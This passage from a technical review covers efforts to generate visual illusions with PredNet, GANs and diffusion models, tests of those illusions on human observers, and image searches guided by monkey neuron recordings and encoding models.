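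| Symmetrical version | Still | No rotation | No rotation in any |
| Fraser-Wilcox variant, colour | Clockwise | Clockwise | 4 clockwise, 4 anticlockwise |

The third row supports PredNet as a model of the illusion. None of the networks predicted rotation when the repeating unit was symmetrical, so they were responding to the asymmetry that people respond to, not to rings in general.

Their directions are much less convincing. Five of the new networks rotated the colour version of Rotating Snakes, four of them in the direction people see. If each had picked a direction at random, four or more would have agreed with people about 19% of the time (6/32). For the Fraser-Wilcox variant, the networks split evenly between the two directions. With a sample of only ten networks, the true share that would reproduce the human direction in Rotating Snakes could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

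The greyscale result is harder to explain. Kirubeswaran and Storrs trained ten more networks on a greyscale copy of the video, in case grey pictures were too unlike the colour original, but none of those predicted rotation either. People, however, see the greyscale version turn quite reliably. Uesaki, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Blue-yellow combination enhances perceived motion in Rotating Snakes illusion*, used the cancellation method on 25 volunteers and analysed the 20 who kept their gaze steady. With brightness matched across the versions, the blue and yellow one was the strongest. The greyscale one still worked, and was about as strong as one in red and green.

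Kirubeswaran and Storrs also found that networks that predicted video more accurately tended to predict slightly less illusory motion. If the illusion were a by-product of predicting well, one would expect the opposite. The trend gives no reason to think that better training would help the networks reproduce the illusion, although a defender of the predictive account could reply that none of them was very good, since three of the eleven (including the shared one) did no better than repeating the last frame. A more accurate video predictor might also be a worse proxy for what people see.

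It is unclear why PredNet predicts motion in still pictures. Kirubeswaran and Storrs suggest that the network's memory of low-contrast areas fades faster than its memory of high-contrast ones. Each new prediction would then blur from one end of a gradient toward the other, and the flow calculation would register the change as movement. This explains gradients better than the hard-edged blocks of Rotating Snakes, and it doesn't explain the greyscale failures.

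### Brightness in people, something else in PredNet

Closer tests suggest that people and PredNet respond to different properties of the same pictures. In *Artificial Perception Meets Psychophysics, Revealing a Fundamental Law of Illusory Motion*, Kobayashi and Watanabe made 12 rings, each repeating black, one colour and white, and varied only the colour's hue. They measured the rotation three observers saw and the rotation PredNet predicted. The brightness of the coloured part explained 82% to 87% of the variation in the speeds each observer saw. It explained 14% of the variation in PredNet's predicted speeds when the brightest and darkest hues were excluded.

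Yellow, the brightest hue, and blue, the darkest, produced strong rotation in opposite directions in both people and the network. For hues of medium brightness, however, the network's predictions did not match the human pattern. Kobayashi and Watanabe point out that PredNet receives red, green and blue values but no separate brightness signal, whereas the eye has cells that respond only to light and dark.

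Kirubeswaran and Storrs tested the shared PredNet on single bars that shaded gradually from one colour to another. Earlier experiments had found that the direction of motion people see depends on which end of such a bar is brighter, regardless of the background. PredNet instead predicted motion toward whichever end stood out more from the background, so changing the background reversed the direction. They also looked for the faster responses to high contrast that neuroscientists have recorded in monkeys' motion-sensitive neurons, but in PredNet's lowest layer, responses to every colour they tried began at once.

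For pairs of bars taken from Rotating Snakes, such as black next to blue, the shared network predicted motion in the direction people report for five of the eight pairs, and never clearly in the opposite direction. The ten new networks gave predictions in both directions for every pair. If Watanabe's team had started from different random weights, they might have published a different result or none.

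### What 293 people saw in EIGen's patterns

Whether PredNet works like human vision is one question, and whether a search that uses it can find pictures that fool people is another. Sinapayen and Watanabe tested the second in March 2025 and published the results in March 2026. They showed ten pictures to 293 people and asked for a rating from 0 (no illusion) to 5 (strong illusion). Two of the pictures were human designs, Rotating Snakes and a Fraser-Wilcox pattern. The other eight came from EIGen:

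- two greyscale patterns evolved for rotation
- two greyscale patterns evolved for expansion or contraction
- two colour patterns
- the program's version of the medaka pattern
- a control

The researchers used the first patterns that scored above 0.8 rather than choosing the ones that looked best to them. This makes the test much fairer than the informal polls of 2021, which could have favored good-looking results.

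They divided each person's ratings by that person's highest rating. If someone gave Rotating Snakes a 5 and an EIGen pattern a 2, the pattern would score 0.4. If someone else saw less motion in both and rated them 2 and 1, the pattern would score 0.5. The normalised scores therefore show how the pictures compared with one another, but not how vivid any illusion was.

Rotating Snakes had a median of 1, far above everything else. The greyscale rotation patterns came next, then the human-made Fraser-Wilcox pattern at 0.25, then the greyscale expansion patterns. The colour patterns, the medaka pattern and the control all had a median of 0.

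EIGen's score did not predict these differences. The colour patterns had passed the same threshold of 0.8 as the greyscale ones, but their median was 0, meaning that at least half of the participants reported no motion in them. For those participants, the patterns are a case of proxy exploitation. About a third of the participants did see some motion in the colour patterns. Nobody saw any in the control, so the participants weren't simply reporting motion in every picture.

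Sinapayen and Watanabe caution that the medians for the evolved patterns do not differ significantly, so their order is uncertain. But they had already written in their 2021 preprint that the greyscale patterns were stronger than the colour ones and that the best human designs were far stronger than either. The survey results matched both statements, which is more persuasive than a ranking noticed only after the data were collected.

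The survey also asked people who saw motion whether the pattern seemed to rotate, to expand or contract, to do both, or to do something else. Most answered rotation, even for patterns in which PredNet had predicted expansion or contraction. A majority saw expansion or contraction in only one pattern, and PredNet had predicted it there too.

This makes the agreement on the rotation patterns weaker evidence that PredNet resembles human perception. Someone who describes any movement in a set of concentric rings as rotation will agree with PredNet whenever it predicts rotation, even if the two have nothing else in common. The expansion patterns are a better test, and the network did poorly on them, although people leaned less toward rotation there than elsewhere. The answers also didn't distinguish clockwise from anticlockwise, so the survey couldn't explain why people in the informal polls had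 seen the patterns move opposite to the direction PredNet predicted.

Some comments suggest that "motion" covered several experiences. Participants described flickering, shaking, and ghostly circles that turned on the white part of the page. One saw the circles move as a whole "but not spin".

### Why a colour-blind proxy did better

Sinapayen and Watanabe got their best patterns from a PredNet trained on greyscale video, but all ten greyscale networks that Kirubeswaran and Storrs trained missed one of the strongest known greyscale illusions. Both results can be true, although they seem contradictory.

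A proxy can guide a search very well without recognising every illusion, as long as the pictures it scores highest do fool people. Suppose people see motion in 100 of the patterns a generator can draw, and the proxy gives high scores to five of those and to nothing else. It would miss 95% of the illusions, but every pattern the search selected would be one of the five. The search would never find the illusions the proxy misses, which may be part of the reason why EIGen produced nothing as strong as Rotating Snakes.

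The networks also differed. Sinapayen and Watanabe recommend using only a network that detects motion in well-known illusions, while Kirubeswaran and Storrs deliberately kept every network they trained. If only four in ten colour networks get Rotating Snakes right, most candidates fail Sinapayen and Watanabe's check, and a network that passes is not typical of networks trained to predict video.

A third possibility is that the greyscale network was no better a model of human vision, but restricting the search to greys removed one way of exploiting it. People's illusory motion depends mostly on brightness, while PredNet's depends on it only weakly. A search in colour can therefore raise its score by arranging hues in ways that affect the network but not people. A search in greys can vary only brightness, so any uneven pattern it finds is uneven in the property people respond to. Nobody has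 tested this directly, but an easy test would be to convert the colour patterns to greyscale and check whether those with the most uneven brightness were the ones that worked on people.

### How much people differ

When Fraser and Wilcox tested their original pattern in 1979, 41% of participants saw no motion, saw motion in the opposite direction from the majority, or saw the direction alternate. Kirubeswaran and Storrs compare this variation among people with the variation among their networks.

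The comparison is limited. In Kobayashi and Watanabe's experiment, the three observers saw speeds that differed by more than a factor of two, but brightness affected them all in much the same way. People seem to follow a common rule whose effect is stronger in some than in others, at least for patterns like Rotating Snakes. Kirubeswaran and Storrs found no common rule among the ten networks. A network's response to pairs of bars didn't even predict its own response to the full picture.

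The variation among people probably also has different causes from the variation among the networks. Beer, Heckel and Greenlee (2008), in *A Motion Illusion Reveals Mechanisms of Perceptual Stabilization*, found that illusory motion of this kind appeared only away from the centre of gaze, and that its strength varied with small involuntary eye movements. Mather and Cavanagh point out that the illusion weakens with age, as does the pupil's response. It also weakens when people look through a pinhole, which fits their theory, because a hole smaller than the pupil keeps the light reaching the eye constant. None of this applies to the ten networks, which differed only because of their random starting weights.

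These differences mean that no single fitness score can be right for everyone. One observer in Kobayashi and colleagues' experiment saw the photograph's ring turn slightly faster than the painting's, while another saw the painting's ring turn twice as fast. A fitness function has to rank one ring above the other. At best it can predict the average response, and when a pattern moves for a third of viewers, hardly anyone sees the average amount of motion.

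### Would other rings have worked as well?

Sinapayen and Watanabe conclude that their results strengthen the idea that predictive coding is involved in illusory motion. The survey does show that a program can produce working illusions without a person choosing among the candidates. But it included no comparison patterns made without PredNet, so it doesn't show whether prediction contributed to the illusions.

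Two comparisons are missing. The first is with random patterns drawn by the same kind of CPPN and arranged in the same alternating rings, but without selection. The single control doesn't provide this comparison. If people saw as much motion in random greyscale rings as in the evolved ones, the effect would be due to the layout and not to PredNet. The second is with patterns evolved using a rival proxy, such as an array of motion detectors.

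With 293 people, the survey measured the response to each pattern fairly precisely, but it tested only two patterns of each main kind, and more participants wouldn't make up for that. Suppose half of all random greyscale ring patterns would make most people see some rotation. Two patterns picked at random would then both succeed a quarter of the time, while ten would all succeed only about once in a thousand tries. Ten evolved patterns shown to 60 people would therefore have been stronger evidence than two shown to 293.

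The results from the ten retrained networks are a serious problem for the claim that learning to predict is enough to cause the illusion. Kirubeswaran and Storrs conclude that predictive coding, at least as implemented in PredNet, "does not reliably give rise to human-like illusory motion". A carefully chosen PredNet could still be useful for finding patterns.

Watanabe's laboratory also varied the training videos in its work on Benham's top, a black-and-white pattern that appears coloured when it spins. The videos included natural footage, computer graphics and simple clips of moving red, green and blue squares. The colours that the predictive network produced changed with the colours of the moving objects in its training videos, according to the National Institute for Basic Biology's *Why Do We See Colors in a Black-and-White Top?* (2026).

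Changing the training and seeing the illusion change is better evidence of what causes it in the network than finding one network that shows it. Comparisons with people also have a weakness, because if the network's colours depend on its training videos, a researcher can probably find some set of videos that produces the colours people see. A more demanding test would be to predict how the colours people see should shift after they watch a particular kind of coloured motion.

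### Ten models built to measure motion

In *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?*, Rosario, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared rival models, though on known illusions and without PredNet. They tested ten existing models that estimate motion in video, some of which are engineering tools and others imitations of the brain's motion system. They showed each one Rotating Snakes in four ways: as a still picture, as a picture that suddenly replaces a white screen, and with small or large jumps that imitate eye movements.

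To score a model, they compared its flow vectors P with the vectors R of a disc that really rotates the way people see it:

ρ = Σ(P · R) / (‖P‖ ‖R‖)

The sum runs over all points in the picture, and ‖P‖ and ‖R‖ are the overall sizes of the two sets of vectors. A perfect match gives 1, rotation the wrong way gives −1, and unrelated motion gives 0. Unlike EIGen's fitness function, this measure takes direction into account. If the whole picture slides sideways, the contributions from opposite sides of the disc cancel and the score is 0.

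However, the sliding lowers the score for any rotation that accompanies it. If a model's output contains a sideways shift three times as large as the rotation, the score falls to 1/√10, or about 0.32, even when the rotation is perfect. Low scores in the eye-movement conditions therefore don't always mean that a model detected no rotation.

Nine of the ten models correctly detected the motion of a disc that was really turning. With the still picture, the engineering models detected little or no motion, and when the picture jumped, they mostly detected the jump. Only Dual, a brain-inspired model, came somewhat close to what people see. With small jumps, it produced patches of rotation in the right direction for the greyscale and blue-yellow versions, and almost none for control pictures with the same colours in a different order. For the red-green version, it often produced rotation in the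 wrong direction.

Even this partial match depended on how the jumps were simulated. Rosario and colleagues then ran 1,000 simulations of each version with jumps of random size, direction and timing, which is closer to how eyes move. The red-green version now came out mostly in the right direction, but the greyscale version scored below zero on average and no better than its control. Only the blue-yellow version matched human perception under both procedures. Dual and PredNet are very different models, but both do poorly on the greyscale picture, which reliably produces the illusion in people.

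Dual has two pathways. The first consists of ordinary motion detectors that respond to changes in brightness, and the second learns to detect motion from more complex features of colour video. A later stage combines their signals over several rounds. The researchers found almost no illusory rotation in the output of the first pathway alone. Adding the second pathway produced some, and the repeated rounds strengthened it. Removing either pathway and retraining the model greatly reduced the match.

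This is some evidence that motion detectors alone don't explain Rotating Snakes, but it doesn't refute Bach and Atala-Gérard's model. Their calculation depends on detectors saturating in a particular way, and the earlier worked example starts from a grey screen, not a white one. The experiment doesn't favour predictive coding either. Dual's developers had trained it to estimate the motion in a video, not to predict the next frame, and it still reproduced part of the illusion. Together with the results from the ten retrained PredNets, this suggests that training a network to predict the next frame isn't enough to produce the human illusion, and isn't necessary to produce part of it.

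Other motion illusions gave different results. In *Neural networks reveal candidate computational mechanisms underlying anomalous motion illusions*, Cheng, Rosario and colleagues (2026) report that models with simple motion detectors account well for the Ouchi illusion, in which the centre of a black-and-white pattern seems to slide against its surroundings. None of the ten models accounted for the central drift illusion, in which sectors of a disc seem to rotate slowly even when the viewer looks straight at them. A proxy that finds new versions of one motion illusion may therefore be useless for another.

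## Generating brightness, colour and double-image illusions, 2019 to 2025

Brightness illusions are easier to score than motion illusions. When two identical mid-grey squares are shown, one on a white background and one on a black background, the one on white looks darker. A light meter gives the same reading for both, so any difference a viewer reports is an error, and the experimenter knows in advance where to look for it. If a vision model outputs an altered version of the picture, subtracting one square's output value from the other's shows whether the model makes a similar error.

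Vision scientists call this effect contrast, because the square's apparent brightness shifts away from that of its surroundings. In the opposite effect, assimilation, it shifts toward that of its surroundings. Which effect occurs can depend on how fine the pattern is, so a picture may switch from assimilation to contrast as the viewer moves closer.

### Training a generator against a vision model

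In *Synthesizing Visual Illusions Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2019) built a program that generates backgrounds for such patches. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator learns to make images that a second network, the discriminator, can't distinguish from real ones. Gomez-Villa and colleagues added a vision model as the proxy. Training repeats five steps.

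1. The generator turns 100 random numbers into a small background image.
2. The discriminator estimates how likely the background is to come from a collection of real textures or photographs.
3. The program pastes two identical patches onto the background and feeds the picture to the vision model.
4. It subtracts the model's output at the centre of one patch from its output at the centre of the other.
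5. It adjusts the generator's weights to increase a weighted sum of the realism and the difference.

Suppose both patches have a brightness of 0.5 and the model outputs 0.46 for the left one and 0.55 for the right. The illusion score is the difference, 0.09. A background that moves the outputs to 0.40 and 0.60 raises the score to 0.20. The patches stay at 0.5 because the generator can't change them. The training uses gradients rather than evolutionary search, but it has the same risk of producing images that fool the model but not people.

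The researchers tried two models as proxies for brightness: RestoreNet, a small network trained to remove blur and noise from photographs, and ODOG, which vision scientists designed by hand to reproduce human brightness perception. Neither model changed during the training.

When the researchers used RestoreNet, left out the discriminator and started with an untrained generator, every picture soon became the same version of the classic illusion, with one patch on a dark background and one on a light background. They count this as a failure because they wanted variety. But it is an encouraging result for the proxy, because a search guided only by the proxy's score found a picture that strongly fools people. A similarly unconstrained search by Nguyen and colleagues had produced coloured static. The fixed patches probably helped by giving the generator fewer ways to exploit the proxy.

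The researchers then randomly chose 100 of the more varied pictures that the proxies had scored as illusions and showed them to ten people. Each person had to say which square was lighter, or that they saw no difference.

| Proxy | Intended square lighter | No difference | Other square lighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODOG | 71.2% | 21.6% | 7.2% |
| RestoreNet | 67.8% | 24.0% | 8.2% |
| Both | 69.5% | 22.8% | 7.7% |

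When people did choose a side, they chose the intended one 90% of the time (69.5 out of 77.2). The program varied which side that was, so a habit of answering "left" can't explain the result. But a much cruder proxy might have done as well, such as the rule that a patch looks lighter when its surroundings are darker. That rule needs no trained network, and nobody compared the two. The small gap between ODOG and RestoreNet means little, because the researchers tuned the weights by hand and couldn't be sure they had found the best ones for either.

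The program also generated colour illusions and pairs of identical striped patches in which one should look more sharply striped, but the test on people didn't include these. Gomez-Villa and colleagues concede that for diagonal stripes, the program produced the intended surroundings but the effect was too weak for a person to notice.

### Errors in the opposite direction

A companion paper gives reason to worry about the colour illusions in particular. In *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2019) trained six small networks to remove noise, blur or both, and tested them on five classic illusions in grey and in colour. The simpler networks shifted the patches in the direction people see in about 80% of cases. A 17-layer network built for practical noise removal hardly changed the pictures, so it showed almost no illusion. Kirubeswaran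 and Storrs later saw a similar trend in PredNet, where better prediction went with slightly less illusory motion.

The researchers then imitated a standard experiment on colour. A person sees a patch on a coloured background and adjusts a second patch, on a neutral background, until the two look the same. For a network, the matching colour is

t′ = argmin ‖r(t*, neutral) − r(t, coloured)‖

where t is the test colour, t* runs over the colours the second patch could have, and r is the network's output at the patch. This is a fairer comparison than reading the output as if it were a picture of what the network perceives, because it only asks when two outputs are equal.

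In people, the coloured background pushed the patch's apparent colour away from the background's, but in all six small networks it pulled the patch's colour closer. In the three deeper networks, the shift was about as large as in people. The researchers found that a simple linear filter reproduces most of what such a network does to photographs, and that the filter mainly blurs within each colour channel. Blurring mixes some of the background into the patch, which would shift the patch's colour toward the background's.

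Only the 17-layer network sometimes shifted in the human direction, and then by very little. The GAN program used this network as its proxy for colour, so the generator was working from a very small error. In their 2022 journal article on the framework, *On the synthesis of visual illusions using deep generative models*, Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues set two conditions for a good vision model. Human illusions should fool it, and illusions synthesised from it should fool people. A network can meet the first condition on a few classic pictures and still shift in the opposite direction from humans when the shift is measured.

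### Colour shifts inside a diffusion model

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. At each step, a network estimates how much of the current image is noise. Some versions use no randomness after the start and can run in reverse, turning a finished picture back into noise, which is called inversion.

Gomez-Villa, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Art of Deception*, inverted the two grey squares and stopped partway. The square on white had become darker than the square on black, as it looks to people. Their formula for a partly inverted image shows where the difference comes from:

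z = √a · z₀ + √(1 − a) · ε

Here z₀ is the original picture, ε is the network's noise estimate, and a falls from 1 toward 0 during the inversion. In a model that works directly on pixels, identical squares have the same z₀, so any difference between them must come from ε, which also depends on their surroundings.

The researchers suggest that flat squares on black and white are unlike the photographs the model learned from, so it distorts them toward what is normal in photographs. They think human vision may do something similar. This can't be the whole explanation, because the small networks in the colour-matching test had also learned to clean up photographs, and most of them erred in the wrong direction.

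The method darkened the marked region by at least a fifth in 84% of 22,366 brightness illusions, compared with 37% for ODOG. However, this score measures only the change from the region's original brightness, so a model that darkened the whole of every picture would also score very well.

To generate new illusions, the user writes a text prompt, marks two regions, and specifies their true colour and the colour each should appear to have. At each denoising step, the program reduces

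L = 0.5 × L_illusion + 1.0 × L_similarity

The first term measures how far each region's average colour is from its intended appearance. The second measures how far the region is from its true colour, and keeps the patch from looking out of place in the scene. As written, both terms depend only on pixels inside the regions, so the change in the surroundings comes from later denoising steps, which fit them to the altered patches. At the end the program pastes in patches of the true colour. This method can produce realistic scenes, which earlier methods couldn't.

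Fifteen people judged whether the two patches in each picture were identical or different. They answered "different" for 64% of 40 illusion pictures and 13% of 40 control pictures, in which the program hadn't tried to make the patches look different. The controls are an improvement on the 2019 test, which had none. But the 2019 observers had to say which patch was lighter, while these observers didn't have to say how the patches differed. The experiment therefore shows that the illusion pictures made the patches look different, but not that they did so in the way the program intended.

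### One picture, two objects

Another group of methods has no model of misperception to optimise. Geng, Park and Owens (2023), in *Visual Anagrams*, used an ordinary diffusion model to make pictures that show one object upright and another after a flip, a rotation or some other rearrangement. For a picture that shows an elephant one way up and a rabbit the other, the program averages two noise estimates at each step:

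ε = ½ [ε(x, "elephant") + v⁻¹(ε(v(x), "rabbit"))]

Here x is the noisy image, v turns it upside down, and v⁻¹ turns the resulting noise estimate back so that the two estimates line up. The program removes some of the averaged noise and repeats. The only guide to the two subjects is what the model has learned about how elephants and rabbits look, and the averaging forces one arrangement of light and dark to serve for both. In one picture with three readings, a teddy bear's nose is also a rabbit's eye and a rock in a waterfall.

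The transformation has to keep the noise similar to the noise the model was trained on. Rearranging pixels does this, but multiplying their values by 1.2 raises the noise's standard deviation from 1 to 1.2, and the model may process the excess as part of the picture. This problem caused spots when Geng and colleagues used a colour correction as the second view to try to recreate "The Dress", a photograph that some people see as blue and black and others as white and gold.

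The transformation must be orthogonal, meaning a rotation or reflection in the space of all pixel values. The method also works with random orthogonal transformations in the sense that both views fit the diffusion model, but the second view is then meaningless to people.

*Diffusion Illusions*, by Burgert and colleagues, makes similar pictures with a different method. *Structure-Semantic Co-optimized Latent Diffusion Model for Fast Visual Anagram Synthesis* (2026) explains that the method optimises a single image until each transformed view matches its own prompt. This is a search with a learned score, but the score measures resemblance to an elephant or a rabbit, not errors of perception. The method allows more kinds of transformation in principle, but Geng and colleagues found that its results were worse and that it was very slow, with ten images per prompt taking more than a week of computing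 on graphics processors.

Hardly any of these pictures are illusions by Sinapayen and Watanabe's strict definition, because a viewer who sees an elephant in a picture of an elephant has made no mistake. Geng and colleagues suggest that their method could count as a way of making adversarial examples against people. But they picked most of their printed examples by hand and measured success with CLIP, a network that rates how well a picture matches a text; the human data came from psychologists.

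### The same pixels in psychology experiments

Pictures of bears and butterflies differ in shape and texture as well as the animal's size, so it's hard to know which difference people are responding to. An anagram, a single image that looks like a bear but becomes a butterfly when rotated, removes most of this uncertainty. Tal Boger and Chaz Firestone used such images in 2025 to study real-world size. When people adjusted the image to the size they liked best, they made it larger when they saw it as a bear than when they saw it as a butterfly, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Images That Change When Rotated Reveal How the Mind Sees*.

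*Controlling for everything* (Firestone and Boger, 2025), a conference summary, reports that people were still faster to judge which of two pictures was larger on the screen when that picture also showed the larger object. But in a search, a target was no longer easier to find when its real-world size differed from that of the other objects. The advantage found in earlier studies may have come from shape or texture.

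Davis (2026), in *Centre-of-Mass Confounds Contribute to Familiar Size Stroop Effects*, noticed that each of the size anagrams had a higher centre of mass when rotated to show the larger object. Davis repeated the on-screen size task with hard-to-recognise silhouettes based on four of the anagrams. A mismatch between centre of mass and picture size slowed people by 9 milliseconds, whereas the original effect was 21 milliseconds in one experiment. Davis concludes that the confound explains part of the original effect. It could conceivably explain all of it, because people answered faster in the new experiment and the 9-millisecond effect was larger relative to the variation between people.

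Boger and Firestone (2026), in *Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images*, ran a similar check using anagrams such as a dog that becomes a boot. In one experiment with 145 participants, people searched about 76 milliseconds faster when the array mixed animals and objects than when it contained only one type. With featureless silhouettes of the same images, the difference was 2 milliseconds, indistinguishable from zero. This is good evidence that orientation and centre of mass did not cause the effect, at least in this task. The researchers still did some of the selecting themselves, generating several thousand images and keeping six pairs that were recognisable both ways.

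*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi et al., 2025) used anagrams to test networks instead. The images in each pair contain the same patches in different arrangements, so a model that relies only on local detail should struggle to tell them apart.

### Has any of this produced a new kind of illusion?

Williams and Yampolskiy (2019) put the number of distinct kinds of static illusion at "perhaps only a few dozen", too few for a generator to learn easily from examples. The GAN and diffusion programs avoid this problem by using a vision model to score pictures, but the score determines which kind of illusion they can find. A program that rewards a difference in the model's response to two identical patches will find new backgrounds for a contrast or assimilation effect, but it can't detect other kinds of illusion.

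Geng and colleagues claim to have made a "new class of illusions", pictures that show something different when their pixels are rearranged, including jigsaw puzzles with two solutions. The puzzles themselves are new and would be very hard to draw by hand. But artists such as Dalí and Escher had long ago made pictures that could be seen in more than one way, and nothing about the puzzles suggests a previously unknown feature of human vision.

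Gomez-Villa told Communications of the ACM that finding a new kind of illusion means "learning new rules of visual perception". She hopes that more efficient ways of training generators will lead to models that imitate perception better and perhaps find something completely new.

Better models may not be enough as long as researchers choose in advance which effect to score. A program could instead reward any large gap between a picture's physical properties and the proxy's output. But this would also reward the proxy's quirks, and with no known illusion to compare the highest-scoring pictures with, researchers would have to show people many pictures to find out whether any worked.

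## Searches guided by recorded brain activity, 2019 to 2026

A search that relies on a vision model can end up finding the model's quirks. One alternative is to score pictures by the responses of a living visual system. A neuron responds within a fraction of a second, so researchers can use an electrode in a monkey's brain to score thousands of pictures in one session.

In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) evolved images for neurons in monkeys using XDream, the genetic algorithm that Xiao and Kreiman tested on network units. They recorded mainly from the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of visual processing where many neurons respond to faces, bodies or places. Each search started from 40 random grey textures. The monkey earned drops of water or juice by looking at a small spot while each picture appeared for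 a tenth of a second. A picture's fitness was the neuron's firing rate from 70 to 200 milliseconds after it appeared, minus the rate in the first 60 milliseconds. The codes for the ten best pictures passed unchanged into the next generation, alongside 30 new codes.

The researchers ran 46 of these searches on IT cortex in six monkeys, and the neurons' responses to the evolving pictures rose significantly in 45. Searches guided by one neuron repeatedly produced a brown object topped by a round pink or brown region with small dark spots. Among 2,550 ordinary pictures, that neuron responded most to the faces and torsos of monkeys. Pictures evolved for a site that responded most to scenes had straight-edged shapes, and those evolved for another site had a black dot on a tan background, which may be a simplified eye. Many of the evolved pictures showed nothing recognizable.

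Ponce and colleagues also compared each site's strongest response to an evolved picture with its strongest response to a reference picture shown during the same search. The response to the evolved picture was significantly stronger in 24 of the 46 experiments, and the response to the reference picture was significantly stronger in one. The other 21 showed no significant difference. One site responded slightly more to photographs of an animal caretaker in a protective mask and gown than to any evolved picture.

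Each neuron also responded more strongly to new photographs that AlexNet represented as similar to its evolved picture than to dissimilar ones. This suggests that the search had found features the neuron responds to in general.

### Few trials and noisy scores

If the aim is only to make a neuron fire, this kind of search measures its target directly and has no proxy to exploit. But a neuron's response to the same picture varies, and Ponce and colleagues showed each picture only once per generation, so the scores were noisy.

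Suppose one picture makes a neuron fire at an average of 100 spikes per second and a better one at 120. In a 130-millisecond window, the averages are 13 and 15.6 spikes. If the counts vary as they would for randomly timed spikes (a Poisson process), the standard deviation of the difference is √(13 + 15.6), or about 5.3 spikes. The worse picture therefore gets the higher score about 31% of the time. Showing each picture four times would reduce this to about 17%, but the search could try only a quarter as many pictures in the same time.

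The algorithm partly guards against pictures that score high by chance, because it shows and scores the ten survivors again in the next generation. The researchers also retested one neuron two days after its search, showing each picture at least ten times, and pictures from later generations still produced larger responses than those from earlier ones.

Time also limits the search. A full search ran for up to 250 generations, each with 40 evolved pictures and 40 reference pictures mixed together. At 0.2 to 0.3 seconds per picture, 250 generations take 67 to 100 minutes without breaks. Sessions lasted one to three hours, depending on how long the monkey was willing to keep looking at the spot.

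Neurons also adapt, responding less to pictures they have been exposed to for a while. During one search, a neuron's response to the evolving pictures rose by about 52 spikes per second while its response to the reference pictures fell by about 16. Adaptation makes scores from different generations hard to compare, but it does less harm to the search itself, which ranks pictures only within the same generation.

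### Optimising on a model of the neuron

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, moved the search back into a computer. Researchers who take this route first record how neurons respond to a set of ordinary pictures, and then fit an encoding model, which predicts a neuron's response from the features an image-recognition network computes:

predicted response = w · φ(x)

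Here φ(x) is the list of features for picture x, and w is a list of weights fitted to the recordings. The model is differentiable, so a computer can optimise pictures by following gradients, and the monkey sees only the finished pictures.

Bashivan and colleagues worked in V4, an intermediate visual area. They tried to drive a chosen recording site as strongly as possible, and separately to drive one site while keeping the others quiet. Their pictures pushed sites beyond the levels that natural images produced. *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) reports that, for the second goal, the pictures came closer to the intended pattern than hundreds of naturalistic images did. But they did not fully produce that pattern, and Bashivan and colleagues describe the method as "not yet perfect".

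Pictures optimised on a model may also fail to transfer to real neurons. Ponce and colleagues report that their evolved pictures were better stimuli than pictures optimised on network models of neurons, which suggests that those models missed part of what the neurons respond to. But researchers can use a model to find pictures that would be slow to find by trial and error, such as one that produces a different response in each of ten neurons.

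### Slight changes to photographs

In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) used an encoding model to make hard-to-see changes to photographs. On the first day they recorded from a small group of IT sites, usually ten. Overnight they fitted the model and used it to perturb a new set of photographs. On the second day they recorded the same sites' responses to the original and perturbed versions.

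Let Δ be the list of changes in the sites' responses and u the intended direction of change, scaled to length 1. The intended effect and the side effects are

intended effect = Δ · u

side effects = Δ − (Δ · u)u

If the goal is to drive only the first of three sites and their responses change by 4, 0.5 and −0.5, the intended effect is 4 and the side effects are 0.5 and −0.5.

In one set of examples, the researchers targeted three sites separately, using 50 photographs.

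| Site | Range for original photographs (spikes per second) | Average for perturbed photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54–294 | 514 |
| 2 | 78–223 | 252 |
| 3 | 27–164 | 152 |

Each recording combines the spikes of several neurons. At the first two sites, the average perturbed photograph evoked a stronger response than any of the originals. At the third, it evoked a response well above that of a typical original, but not above that of the strongest one.

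The researchers then set more complicated goals involving ten sites at once. The intended effect was typically 2.7 standard deviations of a site's normal variation between pictures, about two and a half times the size of the side effects. The encoding model overestimated both the effect and the precision, but it was fairly good at ranking patterns of activity by how easy they would be to produce.

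They also tried casual smartphone photographs, showing a sequence of crops from each to imitate a moving gaze. The changes at six sites, averaged across 11 different perturbations of the crops, spelled "MIT" when plotted as a grid. The model had predicted that no single perturbation would work on every photograph, so the program had to design a new one for each crop.

Gaziv and colleagues describe the perturbations as nearly imperceptible, but they judged this by eye and didn't ask the monkeys to report anything. "Precision" refers only to the recorded sites, and the perturbations could have had large effects on the many unrecorded neurons.

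### Good prediction and poor control

The choice of network affects how well an encoding model can control neurons, even when the networks predict responses equally well. According to *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025), Jacob Prince and colleagues studied this by recording five macaques' neural responses to about 1,000 natural images, fitting encoding models to ten networks overnight, and altering photographs to produce specified levels of firing.

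*Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* reports an early comparison between a standard and a robust version of the same network. Their predictions for natural images were almost equally accurate, but the robust version controlled the neurons much better. The team also made pictures for which the two versions gave opposite predictions. The neurons responded in the direction the robust version predicted, according to *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli* (2025).

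In *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) summarise the larger study and offer an explanation. Models that failed to control neurons tended to add fine detail that had little effect on the neurons. Some of these models could still predict which pictures made with other models would control the neurons.

The explanation concerns features that hardly vary in natural images. Suppose a neuron responds only to a coarse feature c, while the fitted model also gives weight to a fine feature f:

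true response = c

predicted response = c + 3f

Suppose that in photographs c has a standard deviation of 1, f has a standard deviation of only 0.01, and the two vary independently. The mistaken term then adds an error of just 0.03. The model's predictions account for 99.9% of the variation in the neuron's response, so no ordinary test would reveal a problem.

A search that follows the gradient changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so it changes f three times as much as c. For a total change of length 1, c rises by 0.32 and f by 0.95. The predicted response rises by 3.16, but the true response rises by only 0.32. If a picture is made using a better model and only c changes, the faulty model predicts the response correctly because f stays the same. A model can therefore work poorly for guiding a search but still accurately predict responses to pictures made using another model.

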